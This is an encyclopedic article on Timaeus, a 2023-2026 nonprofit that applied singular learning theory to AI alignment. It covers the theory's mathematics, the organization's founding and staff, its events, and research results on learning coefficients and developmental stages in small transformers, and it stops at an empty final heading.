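# Timaeus: the research organization that applied singular learning theory to AI alignment, 2023 to 2026

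## Singular learning theory and how it reached alignment research

Timaeus was a nonprofit research organization that applied singular learning theory (SLT), a branch of mathematical statistics, to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. It was announced in October 2023 and worked closely with the mathematician Daniel Murfet and his group at the University of Melbourne. In June 2026, its leaders and researchers from the UK AI Security Institute founded Sequent, an alignment nonprofit soon renamed Resolution, and Timaeus merged into it.

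Singular learning theory is much older than Timaeus. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it over some twenty years, mostly with his students and a few collaborators, and for most of that time hardly anyone in AI safety had heard of it.

### Many weights, one function

A long list of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, determines how a neural network turns inputs into outputs. Classical statistics assumes that changing a model's parameters always changes its behaviour. Statisticians call models that meet this assumption regular. Linear regression is regular, but neural networks are not. Many neural networks use units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. Doubling the weights coming into such a unit and halving the weight going out doesn't change what the network computes.

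Models of this kind are singular. The formal test uses the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to small changes in its parameters. In a singular model, this matrix is degenerate at some parameter values, meaning that the parameters can move in some direction without changing the predictions to first order. Slides by Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a researcher on the team that became Timaeus, give about the smallest network that shows this, y = a·tanh(bx), which has two weights. If either weight is zero, the output is zero whatever the other weight is. The weights that compute the zero function therefore form two crossing lines in the plane, and the point where they cross is a singularity in the geometric sense.

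The doubling-and-halving trick works everywhere in a ReLU network, so on its own it would be a technical nuisance. In a 2024 interview with Daniel Filan, *31 - Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet called such symmetries boring. He was interested in how the amount of freedom differs from one setting of the weights to another. A solution that leaves half its units idle can vary in many more ways than one that uses them all.

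Watanabe's measure of this freedom is the learning coefficient, written λ and also called the real log canonical threshold (RLCT). It is defined using the set of weights, near the best weights in some neighbourhood, whose loss (error) is within a small amount ε of the best. As ε shrinks, the volume of this set shrinks roughly in proportion to ε raised to the power λ. With a single weight w and a loss of w², the set has a width proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. A loss of w⁴ is flatter near its minimum, so the width is proportional to ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4.

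In a regular model with d parameters, λ is always d/2, so the parameter count determines λ. In a singular model λ can be much smaller, which is why the parameter count overstates complexity. The example Murfet gave Filan has ten parameters, but its loss is a sum of eight squares. Two parameters are therefore free, and λ is 4, compared with 5 for a regular model with ten parameters. In the tanh network, the loss near the crossing point behaves like a²b², so λ is 1/2, the same as for a regular model with one parameter, although the network has two.

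Carroll (2023), in *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, pointed out that discarding the free directions and counting the rest does not always work. In his example, every second derivative of the loss is zero at the minimum, so this method would assign the model zero dimensions even though the loss isn't flat. The volume definition handles such cases and can give fractional dimensions. Applied near a particular set of trained weights, it gives the local learning coefficient (LLC). Nobody can calculate the LLC exactly for real networks, so researchers estimate it by sampling nearby weights.

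### The free energy formula

SLT is a theory of Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner spreads probability over all possible weights and revises it as data arrive, and the revised distribution is the posterior. After n data points, the posterior probability of a region of weight space is proportional to an integral over that region of the prior probability times e^(−n × loss). The region's free energy F is minus the logarithm of that integral, so low free energy means high probability. Watanabe proved that for large n

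F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of data points, L is the average loss per data point at the best weights in the region, λ is the learning coefficient there, and log is the natural logarithm. The first term penalizes inaccuracy and the second penalizes complexity. The second term follows from the volume definition. With n data points, the weights that still count are those whose loss is within about 1/n of the best. Their volume is about n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm is λ log n. Replacing λ with d/2 gives the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which statisticians have long used to choose between regular models.

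Suppose region A has λ = 2, and region B has λ = 10 and a loss lower by 0.01. Compared with A, B has an extra complexity penalty of 8 log n and an accuracy advantage of 0.01n. With little data, the penalty is larger and the posterior favours A. The two terms are equal when n is about 7,100, and above that the posterior favours B. The change is abrupt. By the formula alone, the odds are about 15,000 to 1 for A at n = 6,000 and about 3,300 to 1 for B at n = 8,000.

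In SLT, a phase transition is a shift like this of the posterior from one region to another. The term comes from physics, where water boils at the temperature where the free energy of steam drops below that of the liquid. In SLT, the term does not mean a sudden fall in the loss curve during training. In practice, networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts one set of weights step by step and never computes a posterior. Murfet told Filan that extending the prediction from growing n to training time was not rigorously justified.

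The formula can also be used to estimate how well a model generalizes to new data. The expected loss on the next data point is the increase in F when n grows by one, which is about L + λ/n. Of two equally accurate solutions, the one with the lower λ should therefore do better on new data.

### From Watanabe's books to alignment

Watanabe set this theory out in two textbooks, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009) and *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics* (2018), known to readers as the grey book and the green book. In *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, Carroll (2023) attributed the AI community's neglect of them to the difficulty of the algebraic geometry and to the Bayesian setting, which is far from how engineers train networks.

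Murfet came to the grey book as an algebraic geometer. AlphaGo and an early paper on scaling laws had persuaded him that deep learning had some real scientific content, and he was looking for a way into the field. By his own account, he first thought the book's theory was crazy, put it away and came back to it later. In October 2020, Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) made the case for the theory to machine learning researchers in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*. They argued that because networks are singular, the common practice of approximating the posterior by a bell curve is not appropriate. The theory still had little influence in the field when Wei, Murfet and colleagues (2023) published the journal version, which they offered as an invitation to the theory.

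Much of the teaching happened in metauni, an online community housed in the game platform Roblox. MUMS, Melbourne's student mathematics and statistics society, credits Murfet, Billy Price, James Clift and Lucas Cantor with creating metauni. The Melbourne group ran a weekly seminar on SLT there, and its students wrote master's theses on the theory. When a sequence of posts on SLT appeared on LessWrong, a forum where much of the alignment field discusses its work, the reading list in LessWrong's *Singular Learning Theory* came from the metauni seminar.

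Gietelink Oldenziel made the connection to alignment when he wrote to Murfet to ask whether SLT could help with the problem. Murfet missed the first email. When Gietelink Oldenziel persisted, Murfet said no, because the alignment work that made sense to him as a mathematician seemed far from statistical learning theory. He changed his mind as he read more and became convinced that AI capabilities would keep improving with scale. He also found it harder to justify spending his life on slow, fundamental mathematics if machines might soon do the same work for a few cents of electricity.

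The wider alignment community heard about SLT from Jesse Hoogland, who wrote his first post on it while in a training programme for alignment researchers. In *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, Hoogland (2023) acknowledged that he owed much to Carroll's thesis and the metauni seminars. The post disputed a popular explanation of why networks generalize, that training settles into broad basins of the loss. Hoogland argued that the basins are really valleys with flat floors, and that the singularities of those floors determine how well a network generalizes. He wrote that his "overall biggest source of doubt" was what Bayesian inference has to do with SGD. The LessWrong sequence grew to six posts, one of them an interview with Murfet. Filan remembered Hoogland telling him about "this weird math theory" at a conference, and said that at some point in 2023 it was all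 anyone was talking about.

By the middle of that year Murfet had proposed a way to use the theory, which he called developmental interpretability. He wanted to study the internal structure of a neural network as a developmental biologist studies an organism, through the stages in which it forms, with phase transitions marking the stages. In a funding application on Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, the future Timaeus team traced the idea to his "SLT for Alignment Plan", a document that grew out of metauni and sketched links between SLT and mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained network. The abstract of Murfet's talk *Phase transitions in learning machines* describes phase transitions as "the basic primitive" for understanding the structure of computation in a network. The launch post, *Announcing Timaeus*, credits him with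 establishing the agenda.

Murfet expected this to help with alignment because it might show how firmly training has fixed good behaviour in a model. Developers mostly steer a model by adding data, such as human ratings of its answers, that reward the behaviour they want. Murfet told Filan that some patterns in data are deeper than others, meaning that they explain more of the data, and that deeper patterns may become more firmly fixed in the network. Reasoning and planning might be deep patterns, and good behaviour added late in training a shallow one. If so, good behaviour could be the first to fail when a model meets unfamiliar conditions. Watching structures form might reveal which are deep. Murfet presented this as a motivating story without much support yet, and it depends on a link between data, training and final structure that nobody had established when he first proposed the programme.

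### Carroll's "Distilling Singular Learning Theory"

The most thorough introduction for LessWrong readers was a sequence of posts that Liam Carroll published in June 2023. Carroll writes in *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)* that the sequence is a more accessible version of his University of Melbourne master's thesis, *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks*, which he completed in October 2021 under Murfet's supervision. The Long Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's long-run future, funded the writing with a grant. Carroll published the introduction and four main posts between 16 and 24 June, to coincide with the 2023 summit on SLT and alignment. He had planned a further post on alignment, but the developmental interpretability agenda took its place.

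The first main post explains regular and singular models and the learning coefficient, λ. It shows that the derivation of the BIC fails for singular models because it requires inverting the Fisher information matrix, and a degenerate matrix has no inverse. Watanabe got around this with Hironaka's resolution of singularities, a theorem of algebraic geometry. The theorem allows a change of coordinates that turns the loss near any singularity into a product of powers of the new coordinates, and λ can be read off from the exponents.

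The second, *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*, explains the free energy formula. Carroll starts with ordinary curve fitting. He generates noisy data from a quadratic and scores four polynomials by the BIC, where lower is better. The quadratic scores best at 62.80, narrowly ahead of the straight line at 63.09, followed by the cubic at 64.83 and a fifteenth-degree polynomial at 87.22. In this example a statistician compares separate models, whereas a singular model has simple and complex solutions in the same parameter space, and the posterior determines their relative weight.

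Carroll illustrated this with a one-parameter loss, (w+1)²(w−1)⁴. The loss is zero at both w = −1, where λ = 1/2, and w = +1, where λ = 1/4, but the posterior concentrates more at +1. He then raised the loss at +1 slightly, making the simpler solution less accurate. The posterior still favoured +1 until n reached about 17, then shifted to −1. He computed these probabilities by direct numerical integration, so the switch does not depend on the approximate formula, which he admitted was poor at such small n.

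The third post analyzes actual but tiny networks, with two inputs and one layer of ReLU units. Carroll classifies every way two settings of the weights can give the same function. Two of these, rescaling a unit and swapping two units, apply to any function. The other two arise only for particular functions. In one, a group of units all reverse direction and the changes cancel out. In the other, the network has more units than the function needs, so one can be switched off or two can together compute what one could alone. Carroll considers this last case perhaps the most important, because it means a large network contains all the smaller ones as special cases.

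In the fourth post, Carroll looked for phase transitions in these networks. He generated data from a true function with two ReLU units, whose weights he rotated towards each other until, at an angle of π/2 (about 1.57), one unit was enough. At each angle, he sampled from the posterior of a two-unit network trained on the data. The posterior jumped to the one-unit solution at about 1.26, well before π/2, when that solution was simpler but still slightly wrong. In a second experiment, with three units that could reverse direction, the posterior never favoured the reversed arrangement, which disappeared as he deformed the true function. The first result is a clear example of what the theory predicts, but Carroll noted three limitations. He judged the transitions by looking at where the samples fell, because estimating λ was too hard. The prior he chose may also have helped the one-unit solution.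 And λ is not strictly defined for ReLU networks, for which Watanabe had proved only a bound on the free energy.

Readers gave the introduction 97 points and the main posts between 31 and 62. The second post scored lowest but drew 17 comments, many of them from a long argument with a sceptic who held that Carroll had shown only that some functions correspond to many settings of the weights, and had given no evidence that SGD finds those functions or that they are useful. Carroll answered that the matter was proved for Bayesian learning, but that for SGD "We don't know yet!" Carroll's own example partly supports the sceptic. Another reader suggested that SGD would get stuck in whichever valley it started in, and Carroll agreed that this happens on the one-parameter loss. He thought networks with many parameters might behave differently, but called the question very much open.

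Other readers doubted that the mathematics needed to be so heavy. One commenter on the introductory post treated a network as a string of bits. Many strings compute the same function, and a function computed by more strings is in that sense simpler, so a random search tends to find it. He asked what SLT added to this, and expanded the comment into a post, *My impression of singular learning theory*. The bit-counting version reproduces the preference for simplicity and the switch to a more accurate solution as data accumulate. But its complexity penalty stays fixed, whereas the penalty in SLT grows with the logarithm of the number of data points, because more data rule out more of the parameters that almost fit. A different reader called the contrast with classical theory a bit of a strawman, since VC theory, an older approach, is already based on the range of behaviours a model can produce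 rather than just its number of parameters, but granted that VC theory fails to explain why neural networks generalize.

Some of the comments were closer to peer review. One reader pointed out that Carroll had left a term out of the free energy and had loosely used Watanabe's name for a related quantity. Matt Farrugia-Roberts, another of Murfet's former students, posting as mfar, added to Carroll's replies about the definitions of singular models. Under the fourth post, a reader noted that modern language models are often trained on each piece of text only once, so the number of training steps rises with the number of data points. He asked whether this might narrow the gap between SGD and the theory. Carroll broadly agreed and thought it could be a useful simplifying assumption.

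## The 2023 summit, the founding and the people

### The summit and the agenda post

Timaeus grew out of the Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit, a two-week meeting in 2023 that brought together people who worked on SLT and alignment researchers. Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet and Stan van Wingerden, a physicist by training, wrote in their Manifund application that they had run the summit. Lin (2023), in *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, gave the dates as 19 June to 1 July, but another announcement gave the last day as 2 July.

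In the first week, the organizers streamed tutorials, called the Primer, from the Topos Institute, a mathematical research institute in Berkeley. The tutorials were meant for anyone with a technical undergraduate degree and covered SLT and the statistical physics and geometry behind it. In the second week, participants met at an inn in Berkeley for research talks, and Watanabe gave a keynote address. About 140 people took part online and 40 in person, and the organizers recorded more than 30 hours of lectures.

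On 12 July, about ten days after the summit closed, the four organizers published the resulting agenda, *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023). It set a timetable for pursuing Murfet's idea of studying a network through the stages in which it forms, starting with six months of checks on whether phase transitions during training were real and common enough to be useful.

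The alignment researcher John Wentworth thought the post understated its case. He argued that a network changes slowly between phase transitions, so observers have time to see where its behaviour is heading. Because extrapolation fails at the transitions, he thought they were the most important thing for safety researchers to detect.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning for alignment, reviewed the post more than a year later. She called the agenda one of the most interesting in the field because it aimed to understand deep learning "head on" and balanced theory with experiment. But she wasn't convinced that phase transitions belonged at its centre. She thought it mattered more that SLT might explain how networks generalize, whether or not they learn in abrupt steps. She also pointed out the gap between Bayesian inference and SGD that had troubled Carroll's readers,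 and noted that SLT does not explain what makes neural networks better than other singular models.

The four had begun planning an organization in June, the month the summit opened. That summer they applied to Manifund for money to carry out the first six months of the agenda, and named themselves as the core team.

### The October 2023 announcement

The founders posted *Announcing Timaeus* on LessWrong on 22 October 2023, and also on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum. Their mission was to use "deep ideas from mathematics and the sciences" to make major advances in technical alignment. Their current focus was SLT and developmental interpretability, and they expected to broaden the agenda over time. Timaeus would work remotely, mostly through online seminars and a Discord server.

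Timaeus is named after the dialogue in which Plato matches the elements of the physical world to regular solids such as the cube and the tetrahedron. The founders acknowledged that Plato was wrong, but saw in the dialogue an early form of the idea that mathematics is unreasonably effective at explaining nature. They left the pronunciation up to readers.

Timaeus's two advisors, Evan Hubinger and David Dalrymple (better known online as davidad), were both established alignment researchers. Hubinger had supervised Hoogland's first work in the field.

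The founders also wanted to bring established scientists into alignment. They argued that the field was short of senior researchers and mentors, and that its young people would take too long to grow into those roles. SLT could give mathematicians and physicists a way into the field. The founders hoped to pilot a course called "Mathematical Methods in AI Safety" at the University of Melbourne in late 2024, but no such course appears in Timaeus' *Latest News*, a dated list of the organization's papers, talks and events up to January 2026.

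A better theory of how networks learn might also help companies build more powerful ones. In the Manifund application, the team had called this risk quite low for the next year and less certain after that. They declined to describe how it might come about, and set aside part of the project for a confidential assessment. In its announcement, Timaeus said it was taking advice and would have "institutional forms" for handling the risk by the end of its current research sprint. Outreach might speed up capabilities too. The founders answered that scientists were already starting to think about AI risk on their own, so the open questions were when they would contribute and what they would work on. This argument supports outreach in general more clearly than it supports teaching people SLT.

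One commenter worried that interpretability could make systems dangerously powerful before anyone understood them well enough to direct them, and asked whether Timaeus would consider not publishing by default. The team replied that it already did not publish by default but decided project by project, and that it saw no significant risk in its current projects. Another commenter favoured a strong presumption towards publishing such research. The two progress reports that followed, in February 2024 and February 2025, do not mention the promised institutional forms.

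### The three full-time founders

Hoogland, the executive director, has a master's degree in theoretical physics from the University of Amsterdam. Before turning to AI safety, he cofounded a health-technology startup that worked on automating care for bariatric surgery patients. According to his MATS alumni profile, *Jesse Hoogland*, he was one of 58 scholars in the winter 2022–23 cohort of MATS, the training programme in which he wrote his first post on SLT. In Hubinger's stream, which dealt with deceptive AI, he became interested in how AI systems develop during training. He was also a research assistant in David Krueger's AI safety lab at the University of Cambridge. He ran Timaeus, led research projects there and gave many of its talks.

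Van Wingerden also has a master's in theoretical physics from Amsterdam, and had been chief technology officer of an algorithmic trading firm. At Timaeus, he first ran operations and finances. Timaeus advertised for a separate director of operations in May 2025, and by August, when it was looking for another research engineer, he had become director of engineering. By then the engineers' work included scaling experiments to models with up to about 100 billion parameters.

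Gietelink Oldenziel was responsible for strategy and outreach. He had a background in mathematics and was a doctoral student at University College London.

### Murfet's position

The surviving versions of the announcement differ on Murfet's role. The version Timaeus posted on the EA Forum lists him first in a core team of four, as Research Director. The LessWrong version lists a core team of three and separately credits Murfet with establishing the agenda "that we are contributing to".

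The EA Forum version is very probably the original. It describes Jake Mendel, one of the collaborators, as an independent researcher, while the LessWrong version lists him at Apollo Research, another AI safety organization that he joined later, so someone edited the LessWrong text after the launch. Murfet also acted like one of the leaders at the time. When a commenter asked what help the group needed, he replied that he had plenty of experience supervising students and running an academic research group, but "scientific institution building is a next ...". He asked for introductions to people who had run distributed research groups or had combined fundamental research with product development.

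Four months later, Timaeus said it had three core members and described Murfet's group as close collaborators. Nobody publicly explained the change, which may have happened only because Murfet still worked for the University of Melbourne.

In practice he continued to direct much of the science. In late 2024, Hoogland told Filan on episode 38.2 of Filan's podcast, AXRP, that Murfet was the person who had "really put forth this agenda". He said Murfet and his students concentrated on theory, while Timaeus ran experiments and tried to scale the tools up to frontier models. This division was never very sharp, and three of the four papers in the February 2024 progress report had authors from both Timaeus and the University of Melbourne.

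In his MATS profile, *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, Murfet writes that "as of early 2025 I left academia to direct research at Timaeus". The post he left was tenured, as Resolution noted in its launch announcement. So Murfet helped found Timaeus and set its research direction from the start, but for more than a year he did so while working as a university professor. By June 2025, the description of a podcast interview on Timaeus's news page called him and Hoogland the "founders of Timaeus".

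### From four people to about fifteen

Timaeus said it started with four people, presumably the core team on the EA Forum with Murfet included. At launch it was also taking on research assistants, beginning with Sai Niranjan and George Wang. By February 2024 it had six people, no longer counting Murfet: the three other core members, two research assistants (Wang and Zach Furman) and a research lead.

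The founders had described a shortage of senior researchers in the wider field, and it held back Timaeus too. In their February 2024 report, they listed senior researchers first among the organization's needs, ahead of computing power and money. Timaeus wanted people who could set research directions and lead projects, and it gained one when Murfet joined a year later.

In February 2025, Timaeus reported a team of eight and expected to have up to twelve soon. It was hiring a research lead, two research scientists and an engineer, and said in the job advertisement that it would probably have an office in Berkeley or London within six months. By August it was encouraging staff to gather in hubs in Berkeley, Melbourne and London, although the jobs remained remote. The whole team met at retreats twice a year.

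There is no published headcount from the time of the merger in June 2026. The closest figure comes from Timaeus's page on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share trained models. The page listed 15 members and 1,943 models in July 2026. Members can include outside collaborators and people who have left, so the staff may have been smaller.

Gietelink Oldenziel turned increasingly to organizing conferences for theoretical alignment research as a whole. In June 2024 he announced ILIAD, a conference on theoretical alignment, on LessWrong. He also announced there a second ILIAD and a 2025 meeting at Carnegie Mellon University on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what an agent is. He still co-signed Timaeus's progress report in February 2025. It is unclear when he left the staff, but he is not among the Timaeus members of Resolution's founding team.

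Carroll, whose posts had introduced many readers to SLT, never appears in the staff lists. Timaeus described him as an independent researcher and collaborator. He co-wrote its early study of how transformers develop and was the lead author of a January 2025 paper on solutions that a network learns and then abandons. Hoogland (2025), in *SLT for AI Safety*, credits him and Gietelink Oldenziel with helping to write the group's 2025 position paper. There is little public record of his work with the group after that.

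### Events, software and mentoring

The organizers followed the summit with three more events in the autumn of 2023, two of them before Timaeus officially existed. From 18 to 21 September, collaborators at the University of Amsterdam hosted an informal workshop, *Machine learning, singularity theory and phase transitions*. The first day covered background in machine learning, statistics and singularity theory, since the organizers expected few people to know all three. The remaining days focused on a new paper from the Melbourne group about estimating the learning coefficient of real networks.

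The Melbourne hackathon began on 7 October and lasted two days. Timaeus organized it with two local groups, AI Safety Melbourne and Responsible AI Development, and held an online demo day in November for people to present unfinished work. Timaeus later cited at least one result from the hackathon. Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob measured the learning coefficient of small networks trained on modular arithmetic and found that it rose with the size of the task the network had to memorize.

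A week-long conference took place near Oxford in November, with academics from Spain, the Netherlands, Australia and Japan. According to *Apply for the 2023 Developmental Interpretability Conference!*, attendance was free, and Wytham Abbey, a manor house outside the city, provided food and lodging. Two further days, for senior researchers only, introduced them to long-term open problems in part of the agenda. This was the most direct attempt to act on the founders' argument about bringing in established scientists. Several academics, including the mathematician Simon Pepin Lehalleur, collaborated with the group, but most of those named at the launch were working with it before the conference.

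Between events, the Discord server was the main meeting place. A weekly online *Singular Learning Theory Seminar* offered introductory lectures and research talks for graduate students, academics and guests from industry. Timaeus also released devinterp, a free Python package that estimates local learning coefficients, with documentation and worked examples for beginners. The package mattered because the sampling has several settings to choose, and newcomers would otherwise have had to write the code from scratch. Timaeus also published a reading list and a list of open problems.

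Mentoring brought in more people. MATS listed both Murfet and Hoogland as mentors for the winter of 2023–24, a year after Hoogland had been a scholar there. Within four months of the launch, team members had also given talks at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and several universities. Hoogland told Filan that they did such outreach so that they could later hand techniques over to AI companies and policymakers. He also suggested to individual researchers how SLT might help with their questions.

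The later events were broader. ILIAD, in August 2024, combined SLT with other theoretical approaches to alignment, including agent foundations and computational mechanics, which studies the structure a system needs to predict a process. That November, Timaeus helped organize the first Australian AI Safety Forum in Sydney. The second ILIAD, called ODYSSEY, ran for five days in Berkeley in August 2025. Timaeus's home page, *Breakthrough Scientific Progress on AI Safety*, lists as its partners PIBBSS, which supports alignment research that draws on other sciences, and Simplex, a research group that works on computational mechanics. From 3 November to 12 December 2025, the University of Sydney was the site of a programme for mathematicians who wanted to contribute to AI safety but had no clear way to start.

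It is hard to say how many people this drew into the field. *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, an entry in an online survey of alignment research, estimates that the equivalent of 10 to 50 full-time researchers work in the area. That range is wide, and the category covers any work on how structures form during training, including work that doesn't use SLT. Hoogland is the only researcher the entry names.

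## What Timaeus set out to test and what it found

In its first progress report, in February 2024, Timaeus named the two uncertainties behind its early research. The first was whether anyone could estimate SLT's central quantities in networks large enough to matter, and whether the theory's predictions would hold there. The second was whether the structure inside networks forms in phase transitions, and how common these are. Estimation went well, but the group ended up with a weaker claim about phase transitions than it started with.

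### Estimating the local learning coefficient

Most of the later work depends on the LLC, the local measure of complexity. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) gave a practical way to estimate it. The first version came out in August 2023, two months before Timaeus launched, and Furman and Wang joined the Melbourne authors in later revisions.

The method starts from Watanabe's formula, F ≈ nL + λ log n. Rearranging it gives λ ≈ (F − nL)/log n, but F is an integral that nobody can compute for a large network. Watanabe had published a shortcut in 2013. If the Bayesian learner gives each data point a weight of only 1/log n, its posterior spreads out, and the average of nL over this wider posterior is close to F. Putting that average in place of F gives the estimate

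λ̂ = (n / log n) × (average loss of nearby weights − loss of the trained weights)

To find the average, a program starts at the trained weights and takes many small steps. Each step moves the weights towards lower loss on a small batch of data, as in ordinary training, but also pulls them back towards the starting point and adds random noise. This procedure is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). The researcher discards the early steps, averages the loss over the rest and puts the result into the formula. The estimate is low around a simple solution, where the noise can push the weights a long way without raising the loss much, and higher around a complex one, where most pushes raise the loss.

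Without the pull, the formula gives the correct learning coefficients for the one-weight losses w² and w⁴. The average loss of the sampled weights is (1/2)(log n)/n for w² and (1/4)(log n)/n for w⁴, so the estimates are 1/2 and 1/4.

A sampling step takes about as much compute as a training step, so the method is practical for large networks, but the researcher has to choose the step size and the strength of the pull. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), which used the LLC to follow small networks learning to sort lists, explains that the pull has to be weak enough for the samples to cover the region around the solution and strong enough to keep them out of neighbouring solutions.

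Lau and colleagues checked their estimates on deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinear units such as ReLUs. These networks can compute only linear functions, but their weights have a complicated geometry. A 2024 result by Aoyagi gives the exact learning coefficients of these networks. The estimates matched the exact values in networks of up to 100 million parameters, even when the weights came from SGD.

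They then trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on small photographs. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each led to a lower LLC and better accuracy on new images. The training loss could not have shown this, because it fell to zero in most runs. Nobody knows the true LLC of a ResNet, so the estimates were useful only for comparing similar models.

The ResNet result fits the theory's claim that simpler solutions generalize better, but it is a correlation. Joar Skalse, an alignment researcher, argued in a 2023 post, "My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory", that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalize. Timaeus linked to the post and the long discussion beneath it in its February 2024 report. A preference for solutions with a low λ helps only if those solutions also capture the real patterns in the data, and the experiment does not show why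 they would.

### From phase transitions to developmental stages

The clearest evidence of phase transitions also came mostly from before the launch. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied a network small enough to analyze by hand. It compresses six numbers, only one of which is nonzero at a time, into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct all six. It represents inputs as arrows in a plane, and in good solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. The polygon can be a pentagon, which leaves out one input, or a hexagon, which represents all six.

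The pentagon has a learning coefficient of 7 and a loss of 0.069. The hexagon is more complex, with a coefficient of 8.5, but has a lower loss of 0.048. The free energy formula predicts that the posterior will switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 data points. When Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior, they found that the switch happened between 600 and 700.

They also trained the network with SGD, starting from poor solutions so that it would pass through several others. The loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly. The flat periods matched solutions the theory had identified, and the estimated LLC rose at each drop. But the switch from pentagon to hexagon, the best-confirmed prediction about the posterior, never appeared in the SGD runs. Chen and colleagues accepted that training transitions and Bayesian transitions need not coincide. They hypothesized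 that every training transition has a Bayesian transition between the same two solutions behind it, but did not claim the reverse. For two of the training transitions they saw, their analysis could not settle whether the hypothesis held.

When Timaeus announced itself that October, the alignment researcher Ryan Greenblatt asked whether anyone had established that phase transitions occur outside toy models. He granted that loss curves are often S-shaped, but he knew of no case that met the physicist's definition, in which the minimum of some energy changes. He suspected that a well-known example from language models had a more ordinary explanation. Murfet replied that researchers could test for a Bayesian transition by checking whether the LLC was higher afterwards. He conceded that nobody had yet established such transitions outside toy models, though he was fairly confident that they exist.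 Greenblatt answered that people who write about phase transitions should say whether they mean more than an S-shaped curve.

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied the method to more realistic networks. They trained a language model with about 3 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and estimated its LLC throughout training. They marked the boundary of a developmental stage wherever the LLC briefly levelled off. This divided training into five stages, and they then looked for what the model had learned in each.

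In the first 900 steps, the model learned which token (a word or piece of a word) tends to follow the current one. By step 6,500 it had learned common longer sequences and had begun to use the position of each token. Over the next two stages, it formed a circuit of attention heads, the components that let a model use earlier text. Between steps 6,500 and 8,500, some heads began to focus on the preceding token. By step 17,000 the model also had induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the fifth stage.

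A second transformer, with about 50,000 parameters, learned to work out a linear rule from examples in its input. It also developed in five stages. It first ignored the examples, then learned to use them, and between steps 40,000 and 320,000 became worse at handling unusually large inputs.

The method found these boundaries without anyone specifying what to look for, and similar boundaries appeared when the group repeated the training. But Hoogland and colleagues presented the two models as case studies and had not shown that changes in the LLC cause changes in structure. They also found stages in which the LLC fell, including the one in which the language model's previous-token heads formed. The LLC rises in the usual account of phase transitions and in the test Murfet had offered Greenblatt. Hoogland and colleagues noted that a lower LLC at constant loss would also reduce the free energy,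 but left a full explanation as an open problem.

In the February 2024 report, Timaeus described the transitions as consistent with Bayesian phase transitions but not necessarily fast in training steps, so it adopted the term "developmental stages" from developmental biology. It no longer expected all structure to form in such stages, only enough to make developmental interpretability worthwhile. The revision was a reasonable response to the evidence, but it did not answer Greenblatt's question. In its 2024 Manifund proposal, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, Timaeus claimed confirmed phase transitions only for simple models and acknowledged that larger models do not change as sharply.

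### Attention heads and abandoned solutions

A single LLC for a whole network gives little information about its parts. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), Wang, Hoogland and colleagues returned to the 3-million-parameter model and measured the LLC of each of its 16 attention heads, varying one head's weights while holding the others fixed. They could also measure the loss on different data, such as computer code alone.

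The heads' LLC curves were similar early in training and then diverged. When a standard clustering algorithm sorted the curves by shape, the groups matched the types of head that the researchers had identified by other means. In the second layer, heads with high LLCs had memorized many common sequences, while those with low LLCs performed simple tasks such as induction or matching brackets. The two induction heads ended with almost the same LLC, but one had a much higher LLC than the other when measured on code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialized in patterns common in code. When they disabled it, the predictions that worsened most did involve more punctuation and special characters.

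The researchers acknowledged that their estimate assumes the weights sit at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. They could not guarantee the accuracy of any value estimated for a transformer, but had reason to think that the values were in the right order. Most of their conclusions about the attention heads depend only on that order.

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues tested the trade-off between accuracy and complexity more directly. They trained a 2.65-million-parameter transformer to predict the next output in sequences of examples, where each sequence was generated by a hidden linear rule. The rules came from a fixed set whose size they varied. The model could memorize the set and identify which rule applied, or it could use ridge regression, a standard statistical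 method that works for any rule. Memorizing is more accurate on the training rules but fails on new ones.

With up to 128 rules, the models ended up memorizing, though those trained on between 16 and 128 first approached ridge regression and then abandoned it. With 362 or more, they learned something close to ridge regression and kept it. The free energy formula could explain the temporary approach to ridge regression, which is simpler but less accurate than memorizing and so has the lower free energy only at first. Consistent with this, the estimated LLC of the memorizing solution rose with the number of rules, and it overtook that of ridge regression at about the number where the temporary approach first appeared.

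Some results fitted less well. The LLC of the memorizing solution stopped rising beyond 32 rules, perhaps because the models had not fully memorized the rules. The formula implies that models should always leave ridge regression eventually, but those trained on many rules never did. Carroll and colleagues suggested several possible causes, including too little training and a real difference between SGD and Bayesian learning, but could not decide between them. Timaeus had said in its 2024 proposal that this project would resolve the apparent conflict with Bayesian theory, but the published paper resolves only part of it.

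### Larger models and outside doubts

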